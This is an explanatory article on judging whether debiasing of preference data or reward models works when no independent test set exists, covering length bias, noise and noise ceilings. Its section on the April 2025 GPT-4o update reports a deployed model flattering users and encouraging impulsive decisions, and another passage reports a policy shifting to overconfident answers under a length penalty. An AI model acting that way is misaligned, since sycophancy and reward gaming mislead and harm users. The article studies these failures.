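# Evaluating debiasing of training data or reward models when no independent test set exists

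## Judging a correction with data that share the error

Developers tune language models using judgements of which of two answers is better. They train a second model, called a reward model, on these judgements to score answers, then use the scores to train the language model further or to choose among its outputs. The judgements contain systematic errors. The best known is a preference for long answers, which a reward model trained on the judgements reproduces. Debiasing means trying to remove such an error by changing the data, the reward model or the scores.

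A team normally checks a reward model against held-out data, but those data usually came from the same annotators, under the same instructions, and have the same bias toward long answers. A reward model without this bias will disagree with the held-out data where those data are wrong, so removing the bias can lower the model's measured accuracy.

### From preference pairs to a policy

A preference pair consists of a prompt, two responses, and a label recording which response a person or an AI judge preferred. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the method it is named after, RLHF, in three steps. Developers train a language model that can follow a user's questions, collect preference pairs and train a reward model on them, and then optimise the language model against the reward model's scores.

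A label has only two possible values and a score can be any number, so something has to connect them. The usual link is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons:

P(response 1 preferred to response 2) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r₁ and r₂ are the scores of the two responses. The probability that response 1 wins depends only on the difference r₁ − r₂. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the labels in the data as probable as possible. Adding the same constant to every score changes none of these probabilities, so a single score means nothing by itself. The formula also doesn't distinguish good reasons for a preference from bad ones. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, the score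 represents whatever aspects of the response the annotator was using.

The policy is the language model that a team trains against the reward model, or whose outputs it selects with the reward model. Best-of-N selection is the simplest route: sample N responses to a prompt and keep the one with the highest score. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, did this with N = 8. They also relabelled a set of pairs with their reward models and trained the language model directly on the new labels (direct preference optimisation, or DPO). Reinforcement learning instead pushes the language model towards higher scores, less a penalty for drifting away from the model it started as. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the policy that this process reaches at its optimum:

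new probability of a response ∝ old probability × e^(score / β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. The exponential matters a good deal for anyone worried about bias. Suppose a reward model gives long responses a bonus of half a point. Between two equally good responses, half a point moves the predicted preference from 50% to 62%, which is easy to overlook in a table of labels. At β = 0.1 the same half point multiplies the odds of the policy writing the long response by e⁵, or about 148. The formula also ties the policy to the size of the scores as well as their order, so two reward models that rank every pair identically can still produce different policies.

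### Bias and noise

Preference labels go wrong in two ways, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mentions both within a few lines: two reasonable annotators may disagree about a pair, and an annotator may reward confidence in an answer that is wrong. Disagreement of the first sort is noise. It varies from one repetition to the next and averages out. The taste for confidence pushes labels the same way each time, so averaging leaves it in place, and that is bias. The feature suspected of causing a bias, such as length, formatting or agreement with the user, is the cue. A simple model puts the parts together:

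observed label = true quality + effect of the cue + noise

A label records only the winner, so strictly the sum describes the margin behind the label. The annotator picks response 1 when the difference in quality, the difference in the cue's effect and the noise add up to more than zero. If the noise is logistic, this is the Bradley–Terry formula again, with the cue's effect added to the scores. In *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) split a reward model's scores the same way, into an underlying reward and a bias term that depends only on the cue.

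In the earlier example of two equally good responses, a cue effect of half a point in favour of the longer one leads a single annotator to pick it 62% of the time. A thousand annotators split about 622 to 378, and the majority picks the longer one practically every time. The extra labels remove the noise but make the wrong answer more stable. Replicates (repetitions of the same measurement) therefore show how large the noise is but don't change the bias.

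Estimating the cue's effect from the data and subtracting it requires an assumption from outside the data. If longer responses win more often, they may be better, annotators may overrate them, or both, and any division of the trend between quality and bias fits the labels equally well. Lamparth and colleagues point out that this ambiguity does not depend on sample size, so collecting more data of the same kind does not help. Huang and colleagues assume that the expected difference in true quality between two responses is zero whatever their lengths, so their method treats the whole length trend as bias. Where longer answers do tend to be better, the method subtracts some real quality along with the error, and held-out data from the same source cannot show how much.

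### Corrections to data and to reward models

A correction here means any change to data, training or scores meant to remove the influence of a cue. Some corrections change the training data. Filtering drops pairs in which the cue seems to have decided the label. Reweighting keeps every pair but gives more weight to those whose preferred response has less of the cue. Relabelling changes the recorded winner, and adding pairs supplies comparisons that natural data lack.

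Kim, Oh and Lee (2025), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, combine relabelling with new pairs. They generate versions of each response that keep the meaning but change the length, and check whether the reward model's ranking of the pair flips. If it flips in more than half of the comparisons, they attribute the original preference to length. They then pair the length-matched rewrite of the originally preferred response with the other response, and label the other response as better. They also add pairs of equal-length responses in which one has lost some of its content, so that the reward model can learn from a difference other than length.

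Other corrections act on the reward model or its scores:

- A length penalty subtracts a fixed amount per unit of length. The version that Huang and colleagues use for comparison takes off 0.001 points per character, so 500 extra characters cost half a point.
- Post-hoc calibration estimates the typical score at each length from responses that the model has already scored, and subtracts that estimate. For 300,000 responses this takes about 30 seconds on one ordinary processor.
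- Removal of a direction works on activations, the numbers inside the network. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, average the activations for verbose correct answers and for concise correct answers, and take the difference of the averages, scaled to unit length, as a direction p. They then replace each activation h by h − α(p·h)p, usually with α = 1, before the last layer turns it into a score.
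- A penalty during training discourages the network from encoding the cue at all. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, add a term to the training loss that grows with the information about the cue in the network's internal state.

Most of these methods reduce some measure of the cue's influence on the available data, so a low value of that measure afterwards is weak evidence that the correction worked. The simplest method subtracts the best linear estimate of the cue's effect. Lamparth and colleagues show that this makes the measured reliance on the cue exactly zero on the data used to make the estimate, whatever the reliance on other data.

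### Why there is no independent test set

An independent test set has labels that do not share the bias being corrected. Most teams instead have held-out data, which are pairs kept out of training but collected in the same way. Zhao and colleagues drew their training pairs and their 5,000 test pairs from a single Anthropic dataset. The preferred response is the longer one in 58% of the test pairs and the shorter one in 40%. Testing on separate pairs can reveal that a model has memorised its training data, but not that it has learned a preference the annotators showed in both sets.

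Buying new human labels is slow and expensive. Lambert describes a smaller contract for preference data as costing about $500,000, with weekly deliveries over perhaps six weeks. The new labels also may not be independent of the old ones. Lambert writes that many biases in preference data reflect habits of human judgement that people don't think to address in the labelling criteria. New annotators given the same instructions would probably have the same habits.

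AI judges are far cheaper than human ones, so the same judge often labels the training data and then evaluates the trained model. Switching to a related judge may not help. *Preference Leakage* (2025) considers three relationships between a judge and the model that generated the training data: they are the same model, one inherits from the other, or both belong to the same model family. It reports that, across several models and benchmarks, judges favoured models trained on data from related models, and that this bias was harder to detect than the biases already known in AI judges.

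A public benchmark may not provide an independent test, because its builders may have drawn on similar preferences. Even if every label is right, its mix of cases can inflate a biased judge's score. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) gives an example from AI judges that compare answers to questions about images. The more informative answer was misleading in only 32% of the original comparisons, and the judges scored above 65%. When the researchers rebalanced the data so that the more informative answer was misleading half the time, accuracy fell to slightly above guessing.

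Some qualities, such as whether a letter of condolence strikes the right tone, cannot be checked against an answer key the way a sum can. Assessing them takes judgement, however careful the assessment. Fein and colleagues mostly tested tasks with verifiable answers, and they concede that many open-ended tasks are crucial but hard to verify.

### Length as the standard example

Researchers study length bias partly because counting characters is easy, whereas detecting sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user, takes judgement. Lambert puts verbosity and formatting among the biases that are easier to find and reduce. Length also has a large effect. Huang and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Singhal and others, in which a reward based only on length reproduced most of the improvements that RLHF had brought with existing reward models.

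Another reason is that preferring longer responses is only partly an error. Kim and colleagues cite studies in which both people and models often preferred the longer response even when the content was the same, which is plainly an error. But annotators are told to choose the more informative response, as Li and colleagues observe, and informative responses take more words. *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases* (2025), a study of text classification, separates length that carries information about the task from length that is an artefact of data collection. In preference data the two occur together, often within one pair.

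A correction should therefore aim for the target set by Fein and colleagues, that length alone should not change the reward when correctness is held fixed. It should not aim to remove every relation between length and reward. Overcorrection means removing legitimate influence of the cue or reversing the bias. Several recent reward models, trained on data that their developers had curated against verbosity, overcorrected. They penalised long answers so heavily in these tests that they often scored a concise wrong answer to a school mathematics problem above a verbose right one.

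### The questions an evaluator must answer

The first question is whether the correction had any real effect. Two training runs on the same data will differ slightly by chance, so a small gain after a correction may also be due to chance. If the change is real, the next question is whether the cue's influence has shrunk, since a correction can alter many scores without changing the cue's influence on the policy.

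Even a clear drop in the cue's influence doesn't show that the reward model has improved, because overcorrection produces the same drop. A new fault may also have replaced the old one. Because cues overlap, a policy trained to score highly can shift from one to another. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution and produced it in a small language model. A length penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the model's stated confidence rose and its accuracy on open trivia questions fell from 0.56 to 0.41.

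Published work seldom answers all four questions. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 studies of corrections and found none with enough evidence to certify success by their definition, which requires a better policy and no shift towards other unwanted cues. In five, true quality fell in at least one setting, though in two of those the fall appeared only when Lamparth's group re-ran the methods. Twelve report a better policy but do not track a stated set of other cues, and the remaining thirteen do not measure the change in the policy's quality. The standard is strict, and a missing measurement does not prove failure, so some of the twelve may well have succeeded.

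## What a score on biased held-out data can and cannot show

Suppose we score the original and the corrected reward model on held-out pairs and keep the one that agrees with more of the labels. If the labels are biased, we may keep the worse model, and we can't detect the mistake from the scores alone. The method works better than one might expect when the labels are only noisy.

### Random mistakes keep the order

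Suppose annotators pick the wrong response in a fraction r of pairs, and their mistakes fall at random, whichever response is better and whatever the model does. A reward model agrees with a label when both are right or both are wrong. If the model's true accuracy is a, the first happens with probability a(1 − r) and the second with probability (1 − a)r. Adding the two gives

measured accuracy = (1 − 2r) × true accuracy + r

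When r = 20% of the held-out labels are wrong, a model that is actually right on 80% of pairs scores 68%, and one that is right on 85% scores 71%. Both scores are too low and the gap shrinks from five points to three, but the better model still scores higher, as it does for any r below 50%. At r = 50%, the labels are random and every model scores 50%, and above that the better model scores lower.

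Toner and Storkey (2024), in *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels*, give the same formula for any number of possible labels. They trained a network to recognise handwritten digits after corrupting 36% of the labels at random, and compared its accuracy on noisy and clean labels after each pass through the data. The results fell almost exactly on the predicted line. Random mistakes therefore mainly increase the sample size needed. When a gap is multiplied by 1 − 2r, detecting it with the same confidence takes about 1/(1 − 2r)² times as many pairs, or nearly three times as many at r = 20%.

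*Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020) calls a small noisy validation set reliable for choosing between models. Its bound concerns sampling error, which is how far a score on a few pairs may be from the score on an unlimited supply of pairs with the same kind of labels. Adding more pairs reduces this error but doesn't make the labels more accurate.

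Toner and Storkey prove that the model with the best score on noisy labels is guaranteed to be the best on the true labels, for every possible set of models and data, under only one kind of label error. The errors must affect every case at the same rate, favour no label, and be rare enough that the right label remains the most likely. To show how selection can otherwise fail, they fitted decision trees of increasing depth to data in which 42% of the labels were wrong and the errors favoured particular labels. The depth with the highest accuracy on the noisy labels had a true accuracy 18% below the best available.

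Toner and Storkey's experiments with neural networks went much better than the theory had led them to expect. They used held-out accuracy to decide when to stop training, on ten noisy data sets with six loss functions. In 93% of the combinations, noisy held-out labels worked as well as clean ones, within the margin of error. Several of the data sets had kinds of errors that the guarantee doesn't cover, and Toner and Storkey say they cannot fully explain the result.

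This reassurance may not extend to comparing a reward model with its corrected version. Deciding when to stop training means comparing snapshots of one network, taken a few passes apart, that probably make much the same mistakes. A correction, by contrast, deliberately changes how the model treats the feature that misled the annotators. Toner and Storkey also show that when label errors are more common in some cases than in others, the noisy ranking is safe if the models' mistakes are uncorrelated with the label errors. Debiasing is an attempt to change that correlation, so at best one of the two models is likely to meet the condition.

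### A bias can reverse it

In an invented example, reward model A is the original and B is the same model after a correction for length. In half of the held-out pairs the longer answer is better, and annotators always label these pairs correctly. In the other half the shorter answer is better, but annotators pick the longer one 30% of the time, independently of the models' mistakes.

| | Longer answer truly better | Shorter answer truly better | All pairs |
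|---|---|---|---|
| A, true accuracy | 95% | 65% | 80% |
| B, true accuracy | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| A, agreement with the labels | 95% | 56% | 75.5% |
| B, agreement with the labels | 85% | 64% | 74.5% |

In the first column the labels are right, so agreement equals accuracy. In the second column the noise formula applies with r = 30%, which gives agreement of 0.4 × 65% + 30% = 56% for A and 0.4 × 85% + 30% = 64% for B. Overall, B is five points more accurate than A, but its agreement with the labels is one point lower.

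A outscores B because the annotators' errors all favor longer responses, as A does, so some of A's mistakes match the labels and count as correct. The annotators mislabel 15% of all pairs. If those errors were spread randomly over the whole set, B would still score 74.5%, but A would score 71% instead of 75.5%.

How much mislabelling does it take? Let q be the share of shorter-better pairs that annotators get wrong. Going from A to B costs ten points of accuracy on the longer-better pairs, and the score registers the whole loss because the labels there are right. It gains twenty points on the shorter-better pairs, of which only 20(1 − 2q) show up in the score. The halves count equally, so B leads as long as

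20(1 − 2q) > 10, which means q < 25%

The two models tie when 25% of the shorter-better pairs are mislabeled, and A scores higher above that rate. If the two kinds of pairs are equally common, the tie occurs at a rate of ½ × (1 − loss/gain), where the loss is how many points the correction loses on longer-better pairs and the gain is how many it adds on shorter-better ones. A correction with no loss scores higher than the uncorrected model until half the shorter-better pairs are mislabeled. A correction that loses 15 points and gains 20 is still an improvement, but it scores lower than the uncorrected model once annotators mislabel more than 12.5% of the shorter-better pairs.

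A perfect reward model would still get the highest score on these labels, 85%. Toner and Storkey prove more generally that, as long as the correct label is still the most likely one in every case, no model scores higher on noisy labels than the best possible model. This result is little help in choosing between two flawed models.

The example also favours B by assuming that A's mistakes are independent of the annotators' mistakes. A learned from the same sort of annotators who labelled the test pairs, so it will tend to wrongly prefer the same long answers as they do. In the extreme case, A gets every pair wrong that the annotators mislabel, while B's mistakes remain independent of theirs. A then scores 95% against the labels, and the crossing point drops from 25% to about 6%.

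### Two worlds that fit the same data

The team in the example doesn't know the true accuracies. It sees that A scores 75.5%, B scores 74.5%, and annotators preferred the longer answer in 65% of pairs (the 50% where it was better, plus 15% where it was not). The same results could also occur if annotators made no mistakes and the longer answer really was better in 65% of pairs.

| | Annotators overrate length | Every label is right |
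|---|---|---|
| Pairs where the longer answer is truly better | 50% | 65% |
| Wrong labels | 15% | 0% |
| Scores against the labels | A 75.5%, B 74.5% | A 75.5%, B 74.5% |
| True accuracy | A 80%, B 85% | A 75.5%, B 74.5% |
| Effect of the correction | improvement | damage |

No analysis of the held-out data can tell the two worlds apart, because the data are identical in both. They amount to a table with one row per pair, containing the prompt, the two responses, the choices of A and B, and the label. Accuracy, the correlation between score and length, and separate scores for the pairs that the longer and the shorter answer won are all calculated from that table. The two worlds differ only in which response was truly better, which the table doesn't record. Any rule that picks B in the first world must therefore also pick B in the second, where B is the worse model.

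Collecting more pairs doesn't help, because the new pairs also lack an unbiased judgment of which response is better. This is true whatever the numbers in the example, since the labels in any set of preference pairs could be correct.

The most informative statistic in the table is how often each model picks the longer answer, which is 65% of pairs for A and 50% for B. Both figures are exact because counting a model's choices requires no labels. However, the correct rate is 50% in the first world and 65% in the second, so the figures show that the correction made the model pick longer answers less often, but not whether that was an improvement.

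Anyone who reads twenty of the pairs may well find padded answers beating good short ones, which would make the second world implausible. But that reader's judgments are evidence that the table did not contain. A small trusted sample is a more careful way to collect such evidence.

Confident learning, a common method for finding wrong labels, looks for labels that a trained model confidently contradicts. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) reports an audit of this kind on images whose annotations left out parts of the object by design. When the model was compared with these biased annotations, the apparent errors were mostly pixels that the model confidently counted as part of the object and the annotation did not. When it was compared with clean annotations, the errors were of the opposite type, and the audit showed much more clearly whether there was a bias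 and in which direction. The paper notes that clean labels are not always available in practice. The method will work less well for a reward model that has learned its annotators' preference for longer responses, because the model will contradict few of the labels which that preference produced.

Without new evidence, the only option left is to make an assumption. In *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, Jiang and Nachum (2019) assume that correct labels once existed and that someone who meant to be accurate, but was biased against certain groups, overwrote them. They show that, under their mathematical version of this assumption, reweighting the biased data is equivalent to training on the correct labels, even though nobody sees those labels. The guarantee holds only to the extent that the assumption does. For reward models, Huang and colleagues' assumption that length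 and quality are unrelated on average, described earlier, serves the same purpose. In the example, making that assumption amounts to taking the first world to be the real one.

Which statistics can be trusted on biased data depends on the form of the bias. *Social Bias Meets Data Bias* (Liao and Naghizadeh, 2022) studies a firm that accepts or rejects applicants from two groups, using records in which an earlier decision maker wrongly marked some qualified members of the disadvantaged group as unqualified. If those errors were random among the group's qualified members, the people still marked as qualified are a representative sample of all of them. A rule that gives qualified applicants from both groups the same chance of acceptance in the biased records therefore also does so when applied to correctly labelled people. A rule that equalises acceptance among unqualified applicants does not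 remain fair in this way, because some people recorded as unqualified are in fact qualified. Liao and Naghizadeh find that other fairness criteria remain reliable under other forms of bias. An evaluator who knew which way the annotators erred, and that they erred at random within the affected group, could therefore still use some statistics from biased data, but could not confirm either condition from the same data.

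### Experiments with two sets of labels

Research on fairness in machine learning has the same problem, with sex or race in place of length. The labels are past decisions, such as who got a loan, and a correction tries to stop a model from copying the prejudice in them. Corrected models usually score lower, which the field calls the fairness–accuracy trade-off. *How to be fair?* (2024) argues that this trade-off is false because researchers measure both fairness and accuracy on data they assume to be biased.

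Testing that claim requires data in which every case has both a biased label and a better one. Lenders and Calders (2022), in *A New Benchmarking Dataset for Fair ML*, built such a dataset from existing school records that showed whether each student had passed an exam. They gave participants limited information about the students and asked them to predict the grades. They expected stereotypes of boys as lazy and immature to influence the predictions, and a preliminary study found a bias against male students. They used the predictions as the biased labels and the exam results as the fair ones. Their fuller account, *Real-life performance of fairness interventions* (2023), reports that some corrections that do well under the usual evaluation do not necessarily do well on the exam results.

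In *ABCFair*, Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024) ran a larger comparison on these data. They trained small neural networks on the guesses for 856 students, applied a range of fairness methods at several strengths, and tested each model on held-out students against both the guesses and the exam results. Accuracy showed the familiar trade-off with fairness when measured against the guesses, but rose with fairness when measured against the exam results. The methods that looked better on the guesses did worse on the exams, so an evaluator with only the guesses would have ranked them the wrong way round.

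The results are averages over five random splits, but they come from one small data set, and Defrance and colleagues ask for more data of this kind. They also describe the exam results as less biased rather than unbiased. Lenders and Calders treat the exam results as fair because every student, unlike a rejected job applicant, had a chance to show what they could do. But a school system can still disadvantage one group before the exam.

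More recent work gets around the shortage of such data by adding bias deliberately. In *No evaluation without fair representation*, Legast, Calders and Fouss (2026) started with education records that showed very small differences between men and women, and treated them as fair. They then subtracted a penalty from one group's scores, added random noise, and converted the altered scores into pass or fail labels. They therefore controlled the size of the penalty and knew every student's original label. They trained models on the altered labels, with and without eight bias corrections, and evaluated them on both the original and the altered labels.

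The scores also reversed on records of 7,040 students in an online science and technology course. Two versions of a method that revises the model's least confident predictions in favour of the disadvantaged group did best against the original labels, but looked poor on both fairness and accuracy against the altered ones. Three other corrections, including one that simply hides the student's sex from the model, looked good against the altered labels but lost a great deal of accuracy against the original ones.

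The correction that scores lowest on biased data is not necessarily the best, since a bad correction can also score low. In the invented example, the ordinary ranking is right until annotators mislabel a quarter of the shorter-better pairs, so an evaluator who doesn't know the mislabeling rate can't tell whether the ranking is right. Legast and colleagues looked for a pattern that would let them infer true performance from biased measurements, and concluded that the relationships they found were not sufficient.

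They also separate biased labels from biased sampling, in which the labels are right but some kinds of cases are missing. Wrong labels distorted only the measures that use labels, such as accuracy, and didn't affect the difference in pass rates between groups. Biased sampling distorted all five of their measures, though usually by less. Preference data can have both problems at once. If the pairs come mostly from prompts that call for long answers, even the rate at which a model picks the longer answer, which uses no labels, reflects those prompts rather than the ones users will send.

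These experiments use classifiers, most of them on tables of student records, and planted penalties are more regular than real prejudice. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) provides some evidence from messier labels, using celebrity photographs in which annotators label subjective features, such as a slightly open mouth, differently. A model fine-tuned on cleaned labels had an F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) 10.18% higher than one fine-tuned on the original labels when both were tested on cleaned labels. None of this shows how often held-out scores mislead developers of reward models. Measuring that would require preference data with two sets of labels.

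### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case in a deployed language model is an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI finished rolling it out on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much weight on short-term feedback and reported that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users.

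In a longer account published on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone. One of them added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

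Before the launch, OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of test questions, generally looked good. The A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new model, also looked good. Measures in such tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. Training had rewarded the model for pleasing users, and the A/B test measured whether users were pleased. If people overrate answers that agree with them, that error affects both the training and the test. A larger test with the same measures would probably have given the same result with a smaller margin of error.

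OpenAI did have one source of evidence that didn't depend on users' approval. Its staff talk to each new model before launch, and some of them said this model's behaviour felt slightly off. They did not name sycophancy, and some were more worried about changes in tone and style. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of its pre-launch evaluations tracked it. With only the testers' vague unease to weigh against good metrics, OpenAI launched the model. It has since called that the wrong decision and committed to blocking launches based on qualitative signals, even when A/B test results are good.

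The case is limited as evidence because OpenAI wrote the account itself, within days, and describes no experiment that removed the thumbs-based reward and kept the rest. The update was also not an attempt at debiasing, but the decision had the same structure. OpenAI compared a new version with an old one, relying largely on the kind of approval that had helped to cause the fault. It learned of the problem by watching how people used the model for two days after release. By Sunday it was changing the model's instructions, and the full rollback, which began on Monday, took about 24 hours.

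## Measuring noise with replicates

An evaluator needs to know how much the measurements vary when nothing has changed before deciding that a correction had an effect. Replicates measure this variation without an independent test set. With preference data, the evaluator can have a person label the same items again, repeat a training run, or rerun an AI judge, since each can give a different result the second time.

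### What to repeat

| Repetition | What stays the same | What the disagreement measures |
|---|---|---|
| The same person labels the pair again after a delay | Person, prompt, responses | Inattention and wavering |
| Another person labels the pair | Prompt, responses, instructions | Wavering plus differences in taste |
| The team retrains the reward model with a new random seed | Training data, method | Chance in the starting weights and the order of examples |
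| The same AI judge compares the pair again | Judge, instructions, order of responses | Randomness in how the judge generates its answer |
| The same AI judge sees the responses in reverse order | Judge, instructions | Dependence on position, plus the randomness above |

People often disagree with their own earlier choices. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about users, had ten participants repeat comparisons after three days. They chose the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. When they had first rated a response only slightly better, they chose it again in 17 of 29 comparisons, which is close to chance, compared with 34 of the other 46. Because the sample is small, the 68% has a margin of error of at least ten points.

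Annotators are more consistent on some other tasks. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were, then rated some pairs again much later with the order reversed. Their ratings changed by an average of only 0.21 to 0.33 points on a five-point scale. Because repeatability varies by task, an evaluator should measure it on the task at hand, and wait long enough between ratings that annotators don't remember their first answer.

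Two people usually agree on between 70% and 80% of preference pairs. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, cite earlier figures of 73% for general instructions and 76% for summaries. *LegalRewardBench* (2026) had people re-check 5% of its 1,331 pairs of legal answers and found around 80% agreement. *TaP* (2025) found close to 80% on 300 samples. Agreement is lower with a finer set of labels. *SocialArena* (2026) gave three annotators a choice of four labels. All three agreed on 39% of samples and exactly two agreed on 53%, so two annotators picked at random would agree about 57% of the time, compared with 25% if they were guessing. Statistics such as Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha correct for chance agreement, with 0 meaning the level expected by chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement.

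An AI judge's agreement with itself depends heavily on its settings. *Labels Generated by Large Language Models Help Measure People's Empathy in Vitro* (2025) reports an alpha of 0.99 between two rounds of labels from the same Llama model. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), repeated runs reached a kappa of 0.89 in one configuration but only 0.39 at a temperature of 0.7 (temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words). A team can make a judge look consistent by lowering the temperature.

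Reversing the order of the responses is a harder test than repeating the same comparison. *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) asked eight leading AI judges to compare answers that differed only in where an advertisement appeared. Even the steadiest judges reversed about a quarter of their decisions when the two answers swapped places. Repeating the comparisons in the same order would not have revealed this, because a judge that favours the first position does so every time. In general, replicates can reveal a bias only if they vary whatever causes it.

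Existing data often lacks replicates. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) needed at least two independent annotators for every response, which many open data sets lack. In one of the sets it used, most comparisons originally had a single labeller. A team without replicates will have to commission second labels for a random subset of its pairs.

### Splitting the variance

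The kinds of repetition measure overlapping things, and subtracting one from another separates them. Suppose annotators rate how strongly they prefer the first response to the second, and the evaluator subtracts each annotator's own average. The remaining variance has three parts:

total variance = shared + personal + occasion

The shared part consists of differences between pairs that all annotators see alike. The personal part is how each annotator consistently differs from the others, and the occasion part is whatever changes when the same annotator rates a pair again. If the three parts sum to 1, the correlation between different people's ratings equals the shared part, because that is all their ratings have in common. Two ratings by the same person also have the personal part in common, so their correlation equals the shared part plus the personal part.

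If ratings correlate at 0.4 between people and 0.7 within a person, the shared part of the variance is 0.4, the personal part is 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3, and the occasion part is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. The team can use these figures to decide how to spend its labeling budget. Averaging three ratings from one person leaves an error variance of 0.3 + 0.3/3 = 0.4, because that person's tastes do not average out. Averaging three ratings from three people leaves (0.3 + 0.3)/3 = 0.2, half as much for the same number of labels.

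The same subtraction works for AI judges. *Labels Generated by Large Language Models Help Measure People's Empathy in Vitro* reports an alpha of 0.80 between a GPT model and a Llama model, and 0.99 between two rounds of the Llama model. If we treat these coefficients as correlations, about 0.80 of the variance is common to the two models, 0.19 comes from differences between them, and 0.01 comes from rerunning one of them, so a third or fourth run of the same judge would add almost no information.

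For a reward model, the evaluator measures the correlation between copies trained on the same data with different seeds, then between copies trained with different seeds and different random samples of the data. The drop in correlation from the first comparison to the second is due to the choice of training pairs. When AI judges grade the resulting policies, every judge should grade the outputs of every training run. Otherwise, a run can look better because its judge was more lenient.

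### The noise ceiling for ratings

Reliability is the shared variance as a fraction of the variance of the ratings. If a single rater has reliability ρ, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of k raters:

reliability of the average = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.4 and three raters, the reliability of the averaged ratings is 1.2/1.8 = 0.67. The variance split gives the same answer, 0.4/(0.4 + 0.2). This is the largest share of the variance in the averaged ratings that a model can explain. A perfect model would reproduce the shared part exactly, and its correlation with the averaged ratings would be the square root of the reliability, √0.67 = 0.82. This correlation is the noise ceiling. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (Maier, Gruaz and colleagues, 2026) describes forgetting the square root as a common mistake.

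Kolling, Moussa and colleagues (2026), in *SCRIBE*, applied this to ratings of how strongly properties such as colour apply to a word. A single rater's reliability was 0.40, but the average of eight raters had a reliability of 0.84, which gives a ceiling of 0.92. Their set of language models correlated with the ratings at 0.73, about 80% of that ceiling.

A ceiling can also show that noise doesn't explain a model's low score. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (Parkinson, Liu and colleagues, 2026) predicted how safe streets look to pedestrians. Disagreement among local raters capped the correlation at 0.737, and the model reached 0.262. A version that did 44% better on the benchmark didn't predict the local ratings any more accurately.

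The reward model also adds noise if retraining changes its scores. In *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026) trained ten copies of each of several image networks and used the average correlation between a network's copies as its reliability. They set the ceiling at √(human reliability × model reliability). If human reliability is 0.67 and model reliability is 0.90, accounting for the model's noise lowers the ceiling from 0.82 to 0.78.

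These calculations assume that raters differ only by noise. Maier and colleagues tested what happens when that assumption fails, comparing five ways of estimating a ceiling from repeated brain recordings, with formulas, simulated data and three real data sets. One common method splits the repetitions into halves, correlates the halves' averages and applies Spearman–Brown. Another subtracts the variance between repetitions from the variance of their average. When every repetition measured the same signal, both methods were accurate, except that they overestimated the ceiling when there were few repetitions and the signal was weak. Correlating one repetition with the average of the others underestimated the ceiling, and including that repetition in the average usually overestimated it.

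When repetitions came from different people, whose brains respond differently, all of these methods underestimated the ceiling, including the one used earlier as an upper limit. For the first two methods, the shortfall shrank in proportion to the number of repetitions. Maier and colleagues recommend then reporting a range from the raw score to the score divided by the estimated ceiling. A model with a correlation of 0.50 and an estimated ceiling of 0.80 would have a range of 0.50 to 0.63.

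Annotators also differ in taste. A reward model trained and tested on the same few annotators can learn their average taste. The estimate counts part of that taste as noise, so the model may score above the estimated ceiling. Counting personal tastes as noise is still correct if the aim is to predict what people in general prefer.

### The noise ceiling for pairs

With a simple choice between two responses, the raw agreement rate is enough for a rough ceiling. Suppose two annotators each err with probability e, independently of each other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

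agreement = (1 − e)² + e²

Solving for the annotator error rate e gives e = (1 − √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2. Agreement of 73% implies that each annotator errs about 16% of the time, so a perfect model would match about 84% of the labels. At 80% agreement, the error rate is about 11% and a perfect model would match about 89%.

If a reward model matches 75% of labels and 16% of the labels are wrong, the formula for random mistakes in the previous section implies that the model is right on about 87% of pairs. Most of its apparent errors are therefore label errors.

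The calculation also assumes that every pair is equally hard, which the participants who repeated their choices after three days showed is wrong. In the extreme case, annotators toss a coin on 54% of pairs and never err on the rest. They still agree 73% of the time (46% + 27%), but now a perfect model matches only 73% of the labels. With independent errors and 73% agreement, the ceiling is therefore between 73% and 84%, depending on how much difficulty varies between pairs. A third label on each pair would help narrow the range by showing whether disagreements cluster on the same pairs.

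### Replicates that agree on the wrong answer

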